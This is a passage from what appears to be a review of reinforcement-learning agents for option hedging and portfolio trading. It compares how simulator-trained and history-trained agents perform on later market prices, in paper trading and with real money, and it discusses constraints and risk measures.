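Realistic tests also tend to be short. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, so over four weeks it is about 3.6. A strategy with a true ratio of 1 needs about four years of trading before its expected result is two standard errors above zero. Researchers can learn more from a short test by backtesting the same frozen policy over the same dates. Both results then include the same market movements, so the difference between them mostly reflects how the orders were filled.

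### A simulator-trained hedge on S&P 500 options

Colombi and colleagues trained a hedging agent entirely in a simulator and then applied it to market data without further training. The agent has sold a call option with a strike close to the current index level. On each of 60 trading days, it can trade the index and a second call that expires about six months after the first.

The second call protects against changes in implied volatility, the volatility at which a standard pricing formula reproduces an option's market price. An option's sensitivity to implied volatility is its vega. The researchers compared the agent with two hedges that traders commonly use. The delta hedge trades only the index, and the delta-vega hedge also trades the second call.

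They prepared and tested the agent in four steps:

1. They fitted the Heston model to option prices on each of 251 trading days in 2018, which gave 251 sets of parameters.
2. They simulated 360,000 episodes from these parameters under risk-neutral probabilities, which remove drift and risk premiums.
3. They trained PPO on a reward of each day's profit minus half its square, after costs of 1 basis point for index trades and 1 per cent for option trades. The agent observed only prices, its holdings and the times to expiry, and could hold between 0 and 1 unit of each instrument for every option sold.
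4. They ran the policy on 1,193 episodes of S&P 500 data from 2019 to July 2022.

The results below are percentages of the index's starting value, averaged over four training runs for the agent:

| | Delta hedge | Delta-vega hedge | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-and-loss volatility, simulator | 1.286 | 0.582 | 0.481 |
| Profit-and-loss volatility, S&P 500 | 1.174 | 0.560 | 0.484 |
| Trading costs, simulator | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
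| Trading costs, S&P 500 | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.059 |
| Average profit, S&P 500 | −0.339 | −0.047 | 0.051 |
| 95 per cent CVaR, S&P 500 | 4.78 | 1.84 | 0.97 |

The agent's profit-and-loss volatility was almost the same on market data as in the simulator. It was 59 per cent lower than the delta hedge's and 14 per cent lower than the delta-vega hedge's, and the agent's trading costs were close to those of the delta-vega hedge. Most of the improvement over the delta hedge came from having a second option to trade, since the delta-vega hedge reduced volatility by 52 per cent without any learning.

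The agent's advantage over the delta-vega hedge depended on 2020, as the profit-and-loss volatility for each year shows:

| Year | Delta hedge | Delta-vega hedge | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.306 |
| 2020 | 2.182 | 1.032 | 0.718 |
| 2021 | 0.581 | 0.255 | 0.378 |
| 2022 | 0.319 | 0.365 | 0.458 |

Over the other three years combined, the agent's volatility was about an eighth higher than the delta-vega hedge's. In 2022, it was the highest of the three.

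The agent did well in 2020 because it had learned from the Heston model to hold more of the second option than the standard delta-vega hedge does. The standard hedge assumes that the implied volatilities of the two options rise and fall by the same amount. In the Heston model, a sudden rise in volatility affects the shorter-dated option more, because volatility tends to return to a long-run level. The agent therefore held 0.77 units of the second option on average in the market test, compared with 0.70 for the standard hedge.

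Suppose 0.70 units of the second option would exactly offset the loss on the option sold if the implied volatility of both rose equally. If the sold option's volatility instead rises by 6 points and the second option's by 4.5, 0.70 units recover 75 per cent of the loss, while 0.77 units recover about 82 per cent. The difference between the two hedges matters most when volatility moves a lot. In 2020, when the index's volatility was 29 per cent, the agent held 20 per cent more of the second option than the standard hedge did, compared with only 6 per cent more in 2019.

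The larger holding may also have helped simply by giving the agent a net exposure to volatility, which in 2020 was about 18 per cent of the sold option's vega by the standard measure. The agent would have gained from a general rise in volatility even if the Heston model had been wrong about how the two options respond. Some of its success in 2020 may therefore have come from a lucky exposure rather than a more accurate hedge.

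The average profits are weak evidence because the 1,193 episodes come from only 15 separate 60-day windows. Colombi and colleagues say the averages cannot be distinguished from zero. This also weakens the evidence for the agent's lead on their overall score, average profit minus half the variance, because about 70 per cent of that lead comes from the difference in average profit. The agent scored −0.07 and the delta-vega hedge scored −0.20.

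The test also applies a 1 per cent cost to option trades throughout, although half the quoted bid-ask spread averaged 1.94 per cent in 2020. The two hedges had similar option costs that year, so a higher rate would probably not change their ranking. Neither the training nor the test includes market impact.

The agent could not exceed its limits on holdings, but the researchers did not train an agent without those limits, so the study does not show whether the limits helped. The cap may have prevented a better hedge, because the Heston model's hedge sometimes requires more than one unit of the second option. The drift-free simulator and the restriction to observable inputs are more likely reasons for the small gap, although the researchers did not test these separately either.

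### Other hedging agents transferred less well

In *Empirical deep hedging*, Mikkilä and Kanniainen (2023) compared training in a simulator with training on recorded prices. One agent learned from Heston paths fitted to 2012 data, and the other from S&P 500 option prices recorded between 2006 and 2011. Both agents passed their output through tanh and rescaled it to a holding between 0 and 1. They adjusted their hedges hourly over five-day episodes, and the researchers tested both on prices from 2013.

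Each agent had lower profit-and-loss volatility than a standard delta hedge. The table shows by how much, calculated from Mikkilä and Kanniainen's results at three levels of risk aversion:

| Risk aversion | Heston-trained, in the simulator | Heston-trained, on 2013 prices | Trained on records, on 2013 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8% | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| 2 | 11.3% | 2.1% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 11.7% | 1.1% | 7.5% |

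Most of the Heston-trained agent's advantage disappeared on market prices. The tanh limit worked equally well in both settings but did not prevent this. The two tests are not fully comparable, because the simulated options all expired in two weeks, while the real ones had a range of strikes and expiry dates. But the agent trained on records faced the same 2013 options and kept a much larger advantage. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Optimal Hedging with Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (Mikkilä, 2020), a Heston-trained agent likewise beat the benchmarks in the simulator but only equalled them on prices from 2012 and 2013.

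Colombi and colleagues prefer simulated training because real data are scarce and a simulator can produce any number of market conditions. They did not train a second agent on recorded prices, so their result doesn't show whether simulated training works better. Their agent could also trade a second option, which let it act on what it had learned about volatility.

Training on recorded prices also has a weakness, because the market may later behave differently. In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, Zernikov (2026) used S&P 500 option records to train agents to short the index as a hedge for a call option they owned. For each test year from 2015 to 2023, Zernikov trained on data ending two years earlier and used the year in between to choose the best version of the agent. There were no trading costs, and the reward penalised daily losses without rewarding larger gains.

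In every year, the agent sold less of the index than a delta hedge would, by an average of 0.009 to 0.052 units. Zernikov attributes this to implied volatility, which tends to rise when the index falls. That rise supports the price of the call and reduces the need for a short position. The variance of bad outcomes was significantly lower than the delta hedge's in seven of the nine years. Total variance was not significantly lower in any year, and in 2023 it was 69 per cent higher.

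The smaller short position reduced the agent's reward most in 2022, when the index fell by 19.9 per cent and rising implied volatility did little to support the call's price. On days when the index and the call both fell, the agent's short position recovered 92 per cent of the average loss on the call, compared with about 101 per cent for the delta hedge. The agent's reward that year was significantly worse than the delta hedge's in all three training runs.

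Part of this policy may have been a bet on the market. An agent that owns a call and sells too little of the index makes money when the index rises, as it did for most of the preceding decade. Buehler and colleagues removed this kind of speculation from their simulator, but Zernikov did not remove the drift from the records. A conventional correction for the link between the index and volatility reproduced only part of the agent's results, so a bet on the market could explain some of the rest.

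Zernikov also froze each year's policy and tested it on every year from its original test year to 2023. The variance of bad outcomes was lower than the delta hedge's in 36 of the 45 combinations of policy and test year. Total variance was lower in only 10 and significantly higher in 17. The policies kept much of their protection against bad outcomes in later years but were poor at keeping results close to zero.

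Zernikov then searched for short formulas that imitate the networks. The one for 2016 sets the holding to

$$\Delta_{\text{BS}} + \sigma\,(e^{m} - 2.949)$$

and clips it to the range from 0 to 1. Here $\Delta_{\text{BS}}$ is the standard delta, $\sigma$ the implied volatility and $m$ the index's forward price divided by the strike. With $m = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the agent sells about 0.046 units less than the delta hedge. On average the formulas did better than the networks they imitated, although they also failed in 2022 and 2023. A risk manager could read such a formula and see that the policy always leaves part of the position unhedged near the strike, which is hard to see from a network's weights.

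### Limit breaches on later prices

Some portfolio studies count how often an agent breaks its limits on unseen data. Zarei and colleagues applied their projection to several fixed strategies and to PPO, which helps separate the projection's effect from the agent's learning. One strategy holds the three sector funds that have recently done best. From 2019 to 2023, it exceeded the loss budget on 23.48 per cent of days without projection and on 0.10 per cent, or about one day, with it. The projected strategy still paid substantial trading costs, partly for the corrections.

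The equally weighted portfolio stayed within the budget without any projection and returned 12.06 per cent a year over the same period. The projection therefore helps concentrated strategies most.

A count of breaches also treats small and large ones alike. Yıldız and colleagues measured the size of breaches, with no filter between the policy and its final trades. When the agent with the mandate in its objective broke a limit, the median excess was 4.6 percentage points of portfolio weight, compared with about 20 for agents without constraints. Its annual volatility was 12 per cent, compared with 19 to 21 per cent for the unconstrained agents. These figures are better evidence that the mandate reduced risk than the number of breaches alone.

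Some tests cover many market conditions but stay within the training environment. *FR-LUX* (Zhang, 2025) keeps portfolio weights within limits through softmax or projection and penalises trading costs and either CVaR or drawdown. The agent had the highest average Sharpe ratio across 20 combinations of market state and trading cost. However, it had trained on the same four market states and the same range of costs, 0 to 50 basis points. The result shows that the agent learned those conditions well, but it doesn't show how the agent would perform in others.

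Saidd's currency agent has also been tested only in simulation. Saidd says the simulation omits conditions such as delays, partial fills and interruptions in price quotes, and recommends paper trading followed by small live trials.

### Paper trading and real money

In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 32 cryptocurrency trading methods, two of which used reinforcement learning. In a backtest on 2025 prices, EarnHFT lost 38.6 per cent and MacroHFT lost 10.1 per cent, slightly more than Bitcoin. Of the two, only MacroHFT went on to paper trading, which ran from 4 June to 21 September 2026.

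MacroHFT gained 38.1 per cent in paper trading. A backtest of the same policy over the same dates gained 41.0 per cent, so the difference in execution reduced its gain by about 3 percentage points. Its maximum drawdown was 16.7 per cent in both tests. Changing the test period from 2025 to 2026 affected its profits far more than switching from a backtest to paper trading did, and Bitcoin rose 30.4 per cent in the later period.

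Of the 14 methods tested in paper trading, 10 earned more there than in the backtest over the same dates. Across all 14, the average absolute difference in return was 6.25 percentage points.

The last stage was four weeks of trading with real money. Yu and colleagues report results for four methods, none of which used reinforcement learning. Only one made a profit, 3.7 per cent, while Bitcoin rose 11.6 per cent. Three of the four earned less than in paper trading over the same dates. Average slippage, the difference between the intended price and the price obtained, was about six times as large with real money, although the delay before execution hardly changed. Paper trading therefore appears to understate slippage, but four weeks is too short to judge the methods' profitability.

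The study does not test whether limits help. MacroHFT could not sell short, and the study included no version that could to compare it with. The researchers also chose each method's position limits and leverage by its performance on 2024 data, which tunes the strategy rather than testing risk control.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *OOM-RL*, describe a much longer experiment with real money. They traded Chinese shares with an undisclosed amount of their own capital for 402 trading days, from July 2024 to February 2026. OOM-RL stands for "out-of-money reinforcement learning", but no algorithm updated a policy from the profits and losses. Language models helped write the trading software, and the researchers changed the strategy after poor results.

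The first strategy came from a simulation without trading costs. It earned large simulated profits with an annual turnover of 67 times the account's value. In the real market, each purchase or sale cost about 0.08 per cent. From July to October 2024, the account returned an annualised 11.0 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent for the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies. The account's maximum drawdown was 16.9 per cent.

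Liu and Chen blame the loss of the simulated advantage on execution costs, which the simulator omitted. At the simulated turnover, however, a cost of 0.08 per cent adds up to about 5.4 per cent a year, or 10.7 per cent if the turnover figure counts only one side of each exchange. Even the higher figure is less than a third of the 37-point shortfall. Poor share selection and a smaller exposure to the rising market probably account for much of the rest.

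The researchers then switched to weekly trading and excluded shares that were hard to trade. In the final phase, which covered 94 trading days from October 2025, the account had an annualised return of 34.5 per cent and a Sharpe ratio of 2.06. The index returned 5.0 per cent. Over so short a period, the Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.6, and the return not explained by the market was not statistically significant ($p = 0.094$). Over the full 20 months, the account gained 30.1 per cent, while the researchers' passive mix of cash, shares, bonds and gold gained 39.8 per cent. They do not attribute the later improvement to any particular change.

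The experiment tests none of the four main measures discussed here. The account held no short positions and did not borrow, and a rule would have stopped trading if the account had lost 20 per cent of its initial capital. Its largest fall from a peak was 16.9 per cent, so the rule never took effect, and the experiment cannot show whether it would have limited losses in a crash.

### Comparing the studies

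This table compares the main studies that tested constraints or risk-based rewards outside training conditions. "Trained on history" means the agent learned from recorded prices, so there is no separate simulator result to compare with the test.

| Study | Measure | Most realistic test | Limit breaches | Change from simulator to test | Was the measure isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombi and colleagues | Holdings from 0 to 1, variance penalty | Later prices | Impossible by design | Volatility advantage over delta-vega hedge fell from 17% to 14% | No |
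| Mikkilä and Kanniainen | Rescaled tanh | Later prices | Impossible by design | Volatility advantage over delta hedge fell from 11–12% to 1–2% | No |
| Zernikov | Bounded holdings, penalty on losses | Later prices | Impossible by design | Trained on history | No |
| Winkel and colleagues (CAOSD) | Simplex with group limits | Later prices | Impossible by design | Return advantage over best penalty method went from 2.2 to 3.0 points | Only against other methods |
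| Yıldız and colleagues | Mandate in the training objective | Later prices | 4.8% of days | Trained on history | Partly |
| Zarei and colleagues | Projection onto a loss budget | Later prices | 0% of days, against 4.05% without it | Trained on history | Yes |
| Orra and colleagues | Projection and penalty for drawdown | Later prices | Maximum drawdowns of 11–28% | Trained on history | No |
| Zhang and colleagues (futures) | Volatility scaling | Later prices | No outcome limit | Trained on history | No |
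| Spooner and colleagues (2018) | Damped inventory profits | Recorded order books | Fixed inventory cap | Trained on history | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues (MacroHFT) | No short sales | Paper trading | Impossible by design | Return fell from 41.0% to 38.1% over the same dates | No |
| Liu and Chen | No short sales, stop after a 20% loss | Real money | Stop never reached | Large simulated profit became a shortfall against the index | No |

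The table includes no real-money test of a reinforcement-learning agent and no paper-trading comparison of an agent with and without a squashing function, projection layer, simplex parameterisation or volatility-normalised reward.

There is almost no evidence on whether any of these measures narrows the sim-to-real gap. To find out, researchers would have to test agents with and without each measure, both in the simulator and in the market. Winkel and colleagues came closest by comparing CAOSD with penalty methods in both a simulator and a backtest, but the backtest covered a single year. The two studies that most clearly isolated a measure's effect, by Zarei and colleagues and by Spooner and colleagues, used recorded prices that the agents' orders could not move.
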